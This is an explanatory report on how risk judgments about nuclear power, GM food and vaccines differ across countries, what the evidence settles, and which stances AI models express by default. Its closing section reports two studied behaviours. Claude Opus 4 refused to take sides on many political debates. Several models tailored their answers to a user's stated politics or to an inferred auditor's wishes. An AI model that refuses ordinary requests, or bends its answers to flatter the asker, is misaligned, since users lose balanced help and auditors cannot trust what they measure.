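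|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 5,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose a small plant has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, and a large plant has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of one that kills 100. Each would cause an average of one death every 10,000 years. Under the British formula, the two are equally safe because each risk is 100 times below the limit. Under the Dutch formula, the small plant just passes, while the large one's risk is ten times the limit.

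But the two countries differ less in practice than their numbers do, because the numbers have different legal roles. HSE's figure marks where a risk becomes intolerable, and HSE expects operators to keep reducing risks well below it. HSE also describes its criteria as guidelines to apply with common sense. The Dutch line was never a hard legal limit, and local authorities had some freedom in applying it, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for those authorities from Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. Ale's *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) compared the two systems and found that they led to very similar land use and levels of risk, despite their different legal and historical backgrounds.

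Countries can also use the same number for different purposes. The Netherlands and Britain both use a threshold of 1 in a million for an individual's yearly risk of death. In the Netherlands this is a legal limit, and nobody may build a house where the risk is higher. In Britain, HSE considers risks below this level broadly acceptable, and its upper limit for members of the public is 100 times higher. An assistant that follows local norms would have to know what each country uses the number for.

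Neither country derived its limit from science alone. Britain based its point on a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. The steep Dutch line was meant to reflect public aversion to accidents with many deaths, although most of the experiments that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed found no such aversion. The Dutch government also applies this idea inconsistently. The doctoral thesis *How safe is safe enough?* points out that Dutch cost-benefit analyses of flood defences count every death equally. Germany's 2005 guidelines recommended distances of 200 to 1,500 metres between new plants and their neighbours, depending on the substance, without calculating how often accidents would happen.

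Official norms also change. The Dutch government concluded that the graph did not match the way citizens and local politicians think about risk. A new Environment Act, in force since 1 January 2024 (Provincie Drenthe, 2024), replaces the numerical approach with "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. But Provincie Zuid-Holland has kept the old reference value in its own policy rules. A user in Rotterdam, which is in that province, could therefore need a different answer about "the Dutch limit" than a user elsewhere in the country.

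### What each cause asks of an adviser

A nuclear reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. If a user says she would never live near a nuclear plant because she believes it could, the assistant should correct her, wherever she lives and however many of her neighbours believe the same.

She may instead know that a serious accident is unlikely, but give great weight to the chance of losing her home town. No statistic shows that to be a mistake. The assistant should respect the weighting and help her work out what it implies, including for other hazards that could force her to leave, such as floods.

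Perhaps she looks after a disabled parent in a village with one road out. Her household's risk then differs from the average, so the advice should differ too. This is the easiest case to accept in principle, but the assistant can only act on it if it knows her situation.

Or she may distrust the operator because it has concealed faults before. Repeating the operator's assurances would then be useless and slightly insulting. A candid assistant would acknowledge that history, explain who has independently checked the safety figures, and admit what remains uncertain. It would also tell her if the inspectors she distrusts have a good record, since some distrust is misplaced.

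These causes can occur together. If the theory of cultural cognition is right, a person's values can lead her to a false belief, and an assistant can respect those values without endorsing the belief. A belief that suits someone's politics may still be true, however.

Specialists in risk communication once assumed that people disagreed with experts because they lacked information. Most researchers have since abandoned this "deficit model" in favour of dialogue, though *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* cites an observation that the model still has followers in industry and government. An assistant that answers every worry with statistics follows the same model.

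### Telling the causes apart in one country

These causes are hard to separate by comparing countries, because wealth, institutions, history and culture all differ at once. Some research designs do better. Experiments that give everyone the same information can isolate the effect of values, studies of immigrants can partly separate culture from surroundings, and polls taken before and after an accident can show what it changed.

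Japan is among the clearest cases, since opinion on nuclear power had been stable for decades and changed within months of the Fukushima accident. But the accident is only part of the explanation, because some of the fear is much older. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which female clerical workers consistently ranked nuclear power highest among the risks they judged between 1983 and 2007.

For most countries the evidence is thinner. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency launched an international survey in 2022 to look for links between people's core values and their views of nuclear risk. The resulting paper, Gilli (2024), in *The Perception of Science, Risk and Nuclear Energy*, reports correlations but does not analyse the reasons behind them. An assistant therefore cannot work out a user's reasons from her country and would do better to ask what worries her.

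## What does the evidence settle about these three risks?

Once an assistant has asked a user what worries her, it has to know whether evidence can settle the worry. Researchers have followed enough children to show that the measles vaccine does not cause autism. They can give only a wide range for the number of people Chernobyl will eventually kill, along with the assumption behind that range. No measurement will show whether she is right to object to leaving nuclear waste for her descendants.

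### Nuclear power

Most comparisons of power sources divide the deaths each source causes by the electricity it produces. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* counts deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | What accounts for most of them |
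|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 25 | air pollution |
| Oil | about 18 | air pollution |
| Gas | about 3 | air pollution |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | one dam failure in China in 1975 |
| Wind | 0.04 | accidents during installation and supply |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | the evacuation around Fukushima |
| Solar | 0.02 | accidents during installation and supply |

The numbers come from different methods. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated the rates for coal, oil and gas in 2007 from power stations in Europe, which have strict pollution controls. Later research has found air pollution more harmful than scientists thought then, and Our World in Data suspects that coal's worldwide rate is between 93 and 224. The wind and solar figures come from a database of accidents between 1990 and 2013 that uses only reports available in English, so it may well have missed some accidents.

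For nuclear power, the calculation assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Dividing their total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that the world's reactors generated from 1965 to 2021 gives 0.028 deaths per terawatt-hour.

The Japanese government attributes one Fukushima death, that of a worker with lung cancer, to radiation and 2,313 to the stress and disruption of evacuation. Evacuees therefore make up 84% of the deaths the table counts for nuclear power. More than 160,000 people left the area just after an earthquake and a tsunami, so it is hard to tell which disaster caused which death. Nobody knows how many people would have died if everyone had stayed. For a user who asks about living near a plant, the local evacuation plan could matter as much as the reactor.

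The Chernobyl figure is much less certain. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* puts the confirmed toll below 100. Thirty people died in the explosion or within weeks, and 19 survivors of acute radiation sickness had died by 2006, mostly of unrelated causes. Many children drank milk containing radioactive iodine. Of the 19,233 thyroid cancers later found in people who had been under 18 at the time, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) attributed about a quarter, or roughly 4,800, to radiation. Perhaps 2% to 8% of these will prove fatal, which would mean between 96 and 384 deaths. The total of 433 combines the 30 early deaths, all 19 deaths among survivors and the upper estimate of 384 cancer deaths.

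Other estimates are far larger. The World Health Organization (WHO) gave a potential death toll of 4,000 in 2005, and estimates in other reports from that decade ranged from 16,000 to 60,000. These projections use the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, raises cancer risk in proportion to its size.

A hypothetical accident shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose it gives 100 million people one millisievert of radiation each, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. Radiation protection specialists commonly put the added risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert. If risk is proportional to dose, each person's added risk is 1 in 20,000 and the accident will cause 5,000 deaths, but if doses this small are harmless, it will cause none. Researchers couldn't tell which is true by counting deaths, because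 roughly 20 million of these people would die of cancer anyway.

The evidence on small doses is mixed. Our World in Data cites a study that found no higher cancer rates in the parts of Ukraine closer to Chernobyl as a sign of a safe dose, but such comparisons can easily miss a small effect. The Ecologist's *Chernobyl*, an article critical of low death tolls, quotes a 2010 UNSCEAR report, which said the evidence tends to favour a response without a threshold for the mutations involved in cancer. The death toll estimates also cover different populations. The figure of 4,000 covers those who received the highest doses, while some of the larger ones cover all of Europe.

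The comparison with coal has a related weakness. Nearly all of coal's deaths are modelled, because doctors can't identify which patients a power station killed, but the 433 deaths from Chernobyl exclude modelled cancer deaths from low doses of radiation. The next table adds those deaths and keeps the Fukushima deaths and the electricity output the same.

| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour | Coal's rate is higher by a factor of | Gas's rate is higher by a factor of |
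|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 | about 870 | about 100 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | about 380 | about 45 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 | about 130 | about 16 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 | about 38 | about 5 |

Nuclear power is much safer than coal in every row, even with the European figure for coal, which is probably too low. An assistant can say so without hedging. The claim that nuclear power is as safe as wind is less certain, because the largest projection would make nuclear about 16 times deadlier than wind. These figures are also averages over the past, and two severe accidents are little evidence for estimating how often such accidents will happen or how bad the next one could be.

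The official findings on Fukushima are more definite. UNSCEAR's chair, Gillian Hirth, said that no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation had been documented (UN Information Service, 2021). The committee thought future effects were unlikely to be "discernible", meaning that studies were unlikely to detect them, but this does not rule out a few extra cancers. Screening found many thyroid cancers in the area. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, UNSCEAR attributed these to sensitive ultrasound equipment, because examining many healthy people uncovers small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed. The assessment still has critics, including Kataoka, who calls it unilateral in *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, an article for a Japanese citizens' group.

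Death rates do not decide whether a country should build reactors. Engineers can estimate how much radiation might escape from an underground waste store over ten thousand years, but not how much people today should pay to protect people living then. Past projects show that reactors often cost more than planned. Whether steady, low-carbon electricity is worth the extra money depends on a country's alternatives and on what else it wants to buy. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and the record of past cases is too short to calculate the chance that a civilian programme will lead to a nuclear war. Specialists can make informed guesses, but people who accept the same guess may still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking.

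### GM food

The most thorough review of GM crops is *Genetically Engineered Crops*, which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2016. Its committee examined about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on the market were riskier to eat than conventionally bred ones.

The committee relied on several kinds of evidence, each with gaps. Chemical analyses compared GM crops with their conventional counterparts. Many experiments in which animals ate GM crops, though often small, together showed no sign of harm. The committee also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in the United Kingdom and Western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no differences in the patterns of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease or food allergy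 that pointed to GM food. Comparing whole populations could reveal only a large effect, and the committee acknowledged that any new food, GM or not, might have subtle effects that careful study misses.

One of the most famous claims of harm came in 2012, when Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported tumours in rats fed a herbicide-tolerant maize. The journal retracted the paper the next year. The European Union then funded a larger set of tests on the same maize, and in 2019 Steinberg and colleagues reported no adverse effects in rats fed it for up to two years.

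Some scientists deny that there is a consensus on GM food. *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a 2015 statement by Hilbeck and colleagues that about 300 researchers signed, objects that nobody has done epidemiological studies of people who eat it. The statement is right about this gap. Denmark records which children receive a vaccine, but no country records who eats GM maize, so the evidence on food is less direct than the evidence on vaccines. But the gap is not evidence of harm, and the signatories did not identify an approved crop that had made people ill.

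They also argued that regulators should assess each crop separately, and most supporters of GM food agree. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make them more nutritious. Laboratory tests showed that the new beans would probably cause reactions in people with nut allergies, and the company abandoned them. An assistant can therefore tell a user that the GM foods on sale are as safe to eat as their conventional equivalents, but not that genetic modification is always safe.

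Much of the opposition to GM crops concerns farming, where the National Academies committee's findings were mixed. Farmers sprayed less insecticide when they grew crops that produce their own. But crops that tolerate the herbicide glyphosate had encouraged farmers to rely on it heavily. Weeds in many places had evolved resistance, which the committee considered a major agricultural problem.

Health agencies also disagree about glyphosate. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic", while the European Food Safety Authority judged it unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two bodies considered different sets of studies, and the cancer agency's classification does not estimate the risk at the doses people encounter. An assistant should mention this disagreement when users ask about glyphosate, though it can give a firmer answer about eating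 GM maize.

Evidence about food safety has even less bearing on seed ownership and labelling. Companies patent many GM seeds and forbid farmers to save and replant them. Economists can measure what this does to farm incomes, but a farmer may object to depending on a company even if she earns more. The National Academies' committee thought that protecting public health did not justify compulsory labels, but added that the question also involves social and economic choices that no technical assessment can settle. A shopper may want a label because she dislikes the seed companies, just as another wants to know whether eggs came from caged hens.

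### Vaccines

The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism goes back largely to a 1998 report on 12 children, which the journal later retracted. Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, using the records of 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010. Every resident has an identification number, so the researchers could link vaccination records to psychiatrists' diagnoses without relying on parents' memories.

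Psychiatrists diagnosed 6,517 of the children with autism. The hazard ratio, which here is the rate of diagnosis among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children, was 0.93 after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and family history. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.02, so the data are compatible with anything from a 15% lower rate among vaccinated children to a 2% higher one. The overall rate was about 130 diagnoses a year per 100,000 children, and a 2% increase would add fewer than three.

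An earlier study by the same group shows why such large numbers are needed. It covered 537,303 Danish children but only 738 diagnoses. The ratio for autistic disorder was almost the same, 0.92, but the interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so that study alone could not exclude an increase of up to 24%.

Some parents accept that the vaccine is safe for most children but worry that it triggers autism in a susceptible few. Hviid and colleagues found no increase in autism among children with other risk factors for it, or in any period after vaccination. One analysis gave a hazard ratio of 1.15 for children with an autistic sibling, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.87. Only 838 children had an autistic sibling when the study began, too few to exclude a sizeable effect in that group.

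The researchers also found less autism among vaccinated girls than among unvaccinated ones (a ratio of 0.79), but an assistant should not tell parents that MMR protects girls. Parents who notice early signs of autism may postpone the vaccine, which would make it look protective, and anyone who tests many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

A newer American study tried to address this timing problem. *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 2.5 million children and found no link between autism and receiving MMR before the age of two. The exact age at vaccination made no difference either.

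Concern has since spread to the aluminium salts that strengthen the immune response to some vaccines. In 2025 Andersson and colleagues published a study of 50 chronic disorders in about 1.2 million Danish children. For each additional milligram of aluminium from vaccines in the first two years of life, the hazard ratio was 0.98 for autoimmune disorders (0.94 to 1.02), 0.99 for allergic disorders (0.98 to 1.01) and 0.93 for neurodevelopmental disorders, which include autism (0.90 to 0.97). Since nearly all Danish children receive some aluminium, the study mainly compares larger amounts with smaller ones. Scott (2025), in *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Children*, notes a public dispute about how to interpret the study's secondary analyses.

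*Aluminium adjuvants in vaccines and potential health effects* (Doyon-Plourde, Chong and colleagues, 2026) supports the Danish evidence. It reviewed 59 studies and found no link between aluminium in vaccines and serious or long-term illness. The only harm it found that the aluminium might cause was small skin nodules, which disappear without treatment and affect fewer than 1% of people who receive certain vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Aluminum in vaccines not linked to autism, other health problems, study finds*. But 37 of the 59 studies were case series, according to HealthDay (2026). Case series have no comparison group and are poor at establishing causes, so the conclusion depends mostly on 11 randomised trials and nine cohort studies. The evidence also came mainly from high-income countries.

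In December 2025 the WHO's Global Advisory Committee on Vaccine Safety, a panel of independent experts, stated that vaccines, including those with aluminium or the mercury-based preservative thiomersal, "do not cause autism". UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) adds that the committee had reached the same conclusion in 2002, 2004 and 2012. The new statement drew on 31 studies from 2010 onwards. Mahatole reported for Reuters that 20 of these found no link and 11 suggested one.

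EMJ's *WHO Experts Confirm Vaccines Are Not Linked to Autism* reports that nine studies suggested a link between thiomersal and autism and nine did not. The nine that suggested a link were weak and had a high risk of bias, and WHO's *Vaccines, thiomersal and autism spectrum disorder* explains that the most rigorous studies did not support one. An assistant that only counted papers would wrongly tell users that scientists are evenly divided.

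People motivated to find a link have not found one either. US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to change its position that vaccines do not cause autism. By August 2026 his own research effort had produced no evidence of a link, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*.

The MMR vaccine can cause a fever and, occasionally, a seizure brought on by the fever. Whether that small risk is worth taking depends on the disease, and measles has returned to places where parents had stopped worrying about it. UC Davis Health (2026) reports 2,465 American cases so far in 2026, 6% of which led to a hospital stay. Technology Networks reports that, at a slightly earlier count, 93% of infections were in unvaccinated people.

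None of these studies shows whether vaccination should be compulsory. In Denmark it is voluntary and free, and 95% of the children in the MMR study received the vaccine. A government that can reach 95% without a mandate has less reason to impose one, but people also disagree about how far a state may override parents to protect other children. Schedules depend partly on where and when a disease spreads. When doses are scarce, deciding who goes first means choosing between aims, because vaccinating the oldest people may save the most lives, while vaccinating younger people may save more years of life.

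### How strongly scientists agree

Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) reports how the same group of scientists answered questions about all three technologies. In 2014 Pew surveyed 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and, separately, the American public.

| Statement | Scientists | US public |
|---|---|---|
| GM foods are generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
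| Childhood vaccines such as MMR should be required | 86% | 68% |
| The country should build more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% |

Pew asked scientists whether GM food was safe, but its nuclear question was whether the country should build more reactors. A scientist who considers reactors safe may still oppose building more because of their cost or waste, so the low figure for nuclear power does not show that a third of scientists thought reactors unsafe. The vaccine question was also about policy, so the share of scientists who thought the vaccines safe was probably higher than the reported 86%.

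The survey is now old, and its respondents were American scientists of every kind, most of whom had no special knowledge of reactors or crops. Support for nuclear power among these scientists was slightly higher, at 70%, when Pew asked in 2009. No obvious successor covers all three technologies, although researchers have since surveyed specialists on single topics. In 2021 Bartoš and colleagues surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. The most common guess among the Czech public was that only half of doctors did.

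Surveys of scientists are few and old, so the grades below are based mainly on how far assessment bodies agree and how direct their evidence is. "Very strong" means that the main assessment bodies agree and the conclusion holds even under the least favourable plausible assumptions. "Strong" means that they agree but the evidence is less direct or has notable critics. "Divided" means that qualified people disagree on a factual question. "Not for evidence alone" marks questions that also depend on values.

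| Claim | Agreement | Main reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The MMR vaccine does not cause autism | Very strong | Cohorts in several countries agree, with narrow confidence intervals |
| Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same electricity | Very strong | True even with 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl |
| Approved GM foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones | Strong | Many studies agree, but none tracks the people who eat them |
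| Aluminium in vaccines does not cause chronic disease | Strong | Trials and cohorts agree, but mostly in rich countries |
| Radiation from Fukushima has not measurably harmed residents' health | Strong | UNSCEAR's finding, which some Japanese critics reject |
| Nuclear power is as safe as wind and solar | Divided | Depends on the effect of very small doses |
| Chernobyl will kill fewer than 1,000 people in total | Divided | Projections run to 60,000 |
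| Glyphosate probably causes cancer in people | Divided | Official agencies disagree |
| A country should build more reactors | Not for evidence alone | Waste, cost, proliferation and the available alternatives |
| Shops should have to label GM food | Not for evidence alone | Consumers' wish to know, set against the cost to producers |
| Parents should have to vaccinate their children | Not for evidence alone | Liberty, protection of others and local vaccination rates |

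## Whose risk judgments do models express by default?

Five AI models favoured vaccine mandates in schools every time two researchers asked them, although evidence alone cannot determine whether vaccination should be compulsory. The prompts did not include any information about who was asking or where that person lived.

### School vaccine mandates

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested how far arguments can shift a model's position on a contested question. They first recorded its default stance, with no arguments in the prompt. They took 107 debates in American society from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against. Many of ProCon's questions lean one way, so they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each question as two opposed positions in neutral wording.

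The researchers put each pair of positions into six prompts, using three wordings with the positions in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Every prompt required the model to choose A or B. They ran each prompt 15 times, which produced 90 answers per debate from each model. Five models completed the full set: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Four models from OpenAI and xAI answered only ten of the most divisive debates.

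All 450 of the five models' answers on school vaccine mandates were in favour, as were 98% of their answers on alternative energy. The paper's introduction mentions employer vaccine mandates, but its results table lists school mandates.

The result on mandates matters because democracies that agree about vaccine safety have different laws on requiring vaccination. A model that favours mandates supports Hungary's compulsory policy over Denmark's voluntary one. A single-letter answer doesn't show what assumptions about parents' rights led to it, or whether the model treated "safe" as meaning "should be compulsory".

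The models also look more united than scientists, 86% of whom favoured required childhood vaccines in Pew's 2014 survey. But Pew counted people, whereas Triedman and Shmatikov counted repeated answers from five models. Ninety identical answers show that a model's preference is stable, but it could still be mild. The forced choice also ruled out some sensible replies, such as "only where too few parents vaccinate voluntarily". And since the debates are American, the answers may reflect American schools and laws.

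Claude Opus 4 refused to take sides in 83.3% of its answers on gun control, and in more than 30% of its answers on each of 19 debates. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that its developer, Anthropic, trained it to keep out of politics. Yet it never refused to take sides on school vaccine mandates, which are also a political question. A user would have no way of knowing which political questions the model would stay neutral on.

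Default stances can also change easily. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. When the larger Llama model was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, all of its answers opposed the law. When one argument in favour was added, 6.7% did. An assistant that searches the web before answering may therefore express the stance of whatever it finds.

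### Vaccine safety

Models' answers on vaccine safety are closer to the expert consensus. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Docus, an Armenian chatbot for health advice. The HPV vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted virus that causes several cancers. In February 2025, researchers posing as 22-year-old men and women held two conversations with each chatbot. They asked 21 to 24 questions each time, some from popular Google searches and others adapted from a questionnaire about vaccine conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that safety data are often fabricated.

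Every answer was either neutral or in favour of vaccination. The researchers found no invented information and no errors in the numbers, although some links were broken or irrelevant. However, the answers were harder to read than the American eighth-grade level the researchers considered suitable for the public. The chatbots' average grade levels ranged from 10.7 for ChatGPT to 13.2, or university level, for Claude.

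Eight conversations about one vaccine are a small sample. "Neutral" could also describe either a chatbot that respects the user's values by leaving the vaccination decision to her or one that creates a false balance by treating fabricated safety data as an open question.

Another audit from the same month was less favourable. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that researchers questioned five chatbots about vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and judged half of the answers inaccurate and incomplete. The researchers deliberately chose subjects prone to misinformation, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. The figure combines all five subjects, so the share of poor answers about vaccines may have been higher or lower. An answer can favour vaccination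 and still leave out something important.

Models clearly favor vaccination when the question is broad. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), six models rated the statement that vaccinations are necessary for public health on a scale from −2 to 2. All six agreed, with scores between 1 and 2, and all six rejected the statement when "not" was added.

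### Stances in ordinary writing

Many people ask an assistant to write an essay or a speech without asking for its opinion, but the text can still express a default stance. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about" a subject, all extracted from real users' conversations with chatbots. Each issue was combined with 1,000 of the templates. Ten models wrote the texts, and Llama 3.1 then classified each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against.

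The researchers counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its texts fell into the same category. All ten models had a clear stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had one on 180 of the 212. That stance was neutral on 69 issues and leaned one way on the other 111.

Two of the issues are close to the technologies discussed here. Cutting carbon emissions was among the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini wrote most consistently in favour, and the ethics of genetic engineering was among the five on which it was most consistently neutral. The second result is only weak evidence about GM food, because an essay on genetic engineering may also discuss human embryos, and a question about ethics is more likely to get a balanced answer than one about food safety.

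The models' stances were also very similar. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different, the average difference between any two models was less than 0.03. The clearest exceptions were on Chinese politics, which the two Chinese model families wrote about more favourably or more neutrally than the others did. On most issues, a user who consulted a second assistant would not get an independent opinion.

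In the forced-choice test, by contrast, models disagreed by more than 80 percentage points on 12 of the 107 debates. The two studies used different models and issues, but the format may explain part of the difference. Two models that write balanced essays about school uniforms could still give opposite answers when they have to choose, if they lean slightly in opposite directions.

Users can usually override a default by asking for a particular view. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for texts on each of the 212 issues being a bad idea, it consistently complied on 197, compared with 167 when they asked for texts on each being a good idea. The stronger a model's default stance, the harder it was to shift.

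### Nuclear power and GM food

Researchers do not appear to have published a systematic test of models' default stances on nuclear power or GM food. Neither subject is among the 26 debates on which Triedman and Shmatikov found the models nearly unanimous, or the 12 on which the models were furthest apart. "Alternative energy" cannot stand in for nuclear power as a topic, since the term often means only renewables such as wind and solar.

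The available evidence is anecdotal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of how similar different models' answers are, includes a sample answer comparing organic and GM food. The answer presents the safety of GM food as the scientific consensus and the health benefits of organic food as debatable. That agrees with the National Academies' conclusion, but one sample cannot show how often models answer this way. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) also used GM food as a topic, but it tested how summaries affect readers, not what models write by default.

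*A Nuclear Lawyer Takes ChatGPT for a Spin*, published in 2023 by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, describes ChatGPT failing to name nuclear power as the country's largest source of carbon-free energy. ChatGPT named another source instead, although its own answer gave that source's share as 7% and nuclear's as 20%. The lawyer wondered whether the model had an anti-nuclear bias, but early chatbots often made similar errors in comparing numbers on subjects where nobody suspected a bias.

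*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is a larger study, but it tested eight models on nuclear weapons issues, specifically escalation and arms control, which have little to do with whether a reactor is safe to live near.

The environmental leanings in *IssueBench* aren't enough to predict how a model will judge nuclear power. A person who wants to cut carbon emissions may support nuclear power because it emits little carbon or oppose it because of the waste, and a model trained on the writing of both groups could take either position.

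### Whose opinions the answers resemble

An early study suggested that models mainly, but not only, express the opinions of rich Western countries. Esin Durmus and colleagues used a collection of questions called GlobalOpinionQA to compare a model's answers with those that people in many countries had given in the World Values Survey and Pew's polls. The model's answers were closest to opinion in Western and South American countries, according to the summary in *AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025).

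Locatelli and colleagues tested eight models on climate change and found that their answers were not consistently closer to those of people in Western countries or any other group of countries. Even Qwen, a Chinese model, differed markedly from the Chinese public. The questions came from the People's Climate Vote 2024, a United Nations telephone survey of more than 73,000 people in 77 countries. Each model had to answer with a single letter, and the researchers compared the probability it gave to each possible letter with the share of people in each country who chose that answer.

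The measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions of answers to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A typical model was 0.34 from the closest country, while a typical country was only 0.13 from the country with the most similar answers. The measure also depends on how varied the answers are, so the models' greater distance doesn't by itself show that they hold views found nowhere in the world.

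Suppose 60% of people in one country and 45% in another answer yes to a question. On the usual definition, the distance between the countries is about 0.13, even though their majorities disagree. A model that always answers yes is about 0.49 from the first country, even though it agrees with the majority there. People within a country disagree with each other, while a model often puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as Durmus and colleagues also noticed. Some of the distance between models and publics therefore comes from the models' uniformity rather than from which answers they favour.

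A separate analysis in the same study found that the models generally expressed more concern than most publics about the effects of climate change on daily life and about future policy. A Llama model, however, expressed less concern about daily life than people in most countries. Most models were closer to human opinion on what governments are doing now. A public can underestimate a risk, so greater concern from a model isn't necessarily a mistake.

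The resemblance is clearer within the United States. Röttger and colleagues compared models with Democratic and Republican voters on 20 issues and found the models closer to the Democrats on 17. The voters were volunteers on a website, so they may not represent either party well. The researchers also warn against inferring a cause from the resemblance. A model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness, without anyone intending it to agree with a party.

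### Concern about everyday risks

Models may also rate ordinary risks as more serious than people do. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a standard questionnaire that asks how risky various activities seem and how likely the respondent would be to do them. The activities cover five areas of life, including money, health and recreation. The models expressed far more concern than people about risks to health and safety, but their answers about what they would do were often less cautious than people's.

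An assistant with this pattern would rate risks as high but also be willing to accept high risks. It might tell a user that riding a motorcycle without a helmet is extremely dangerous, and also that it would try it. A model has no body to injure, so its answers about its own behaviour are hard to interpret. Its ratings of danger are more relevant to users, because an assistant that exaggerates everyday risks will give overly cautious advice.

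These results may not apply to the three technologies, because the questionnaire covers risks that people choose for themselves. Many of the models, including Llama 2 and Google's Bard, were also old when the study appeared. The study therefore gives little reason to expect a current assistant to exaggerate its warnings about reactors or vaccines.

### How reliable the measurements are

Small changes in a prompt can change the stance a test records. In *MILLSTONE*, the models' answers split exactly 83.3% to 16.7% on medical marijuana, on space colonisation and, in the opposite direction, on the Iraq war. One-sixth is 16.7%, so the most likely explanation is that one of the six prompts consistently produced the opposite answer. If so, a researcher using only that prompt would have reported that all five models opposed medical marijuana.

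Adding "not" to a statement can also change the strength of an answer. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Grok-4.1-fast gave 1.01 out of 2 to the statement that vaccinations are necessary but a full −2 to the statement that they are not, whereas a consistent respondent would have given scores of the same size. Even identical prompts can produce different answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests on models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) conclude that this sensitivity casts doubt on the assumption that a model has stable traits at all.

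The vaccine mandate result is less vulnerable to this objection than most results, because it was the same across three wordings, both orders and five models. But it could still depend on the forced choice, and nobody knows whether the same models would recommend mandates in an ordinary conversation.

Models also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking, which is a harder problem to fix. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. They varied only an introductory sentence in which the user stated a political identity.

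| What the user claimed to be | Questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nothing stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably putting these questions to them, and 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. In a smaller test, they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, and 75% of the time the models picked the one Democrats prefer. They conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model treats an auditor, but caution that a model's account of its own reasons may not match how it produces an answer.

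They also emphasize that the Republican introduction had a far larger effect than the Democratic one. Part of that difference arises because the share started at 70% to 77%, so it could rise by at most 30 points but fall by as much as 77.

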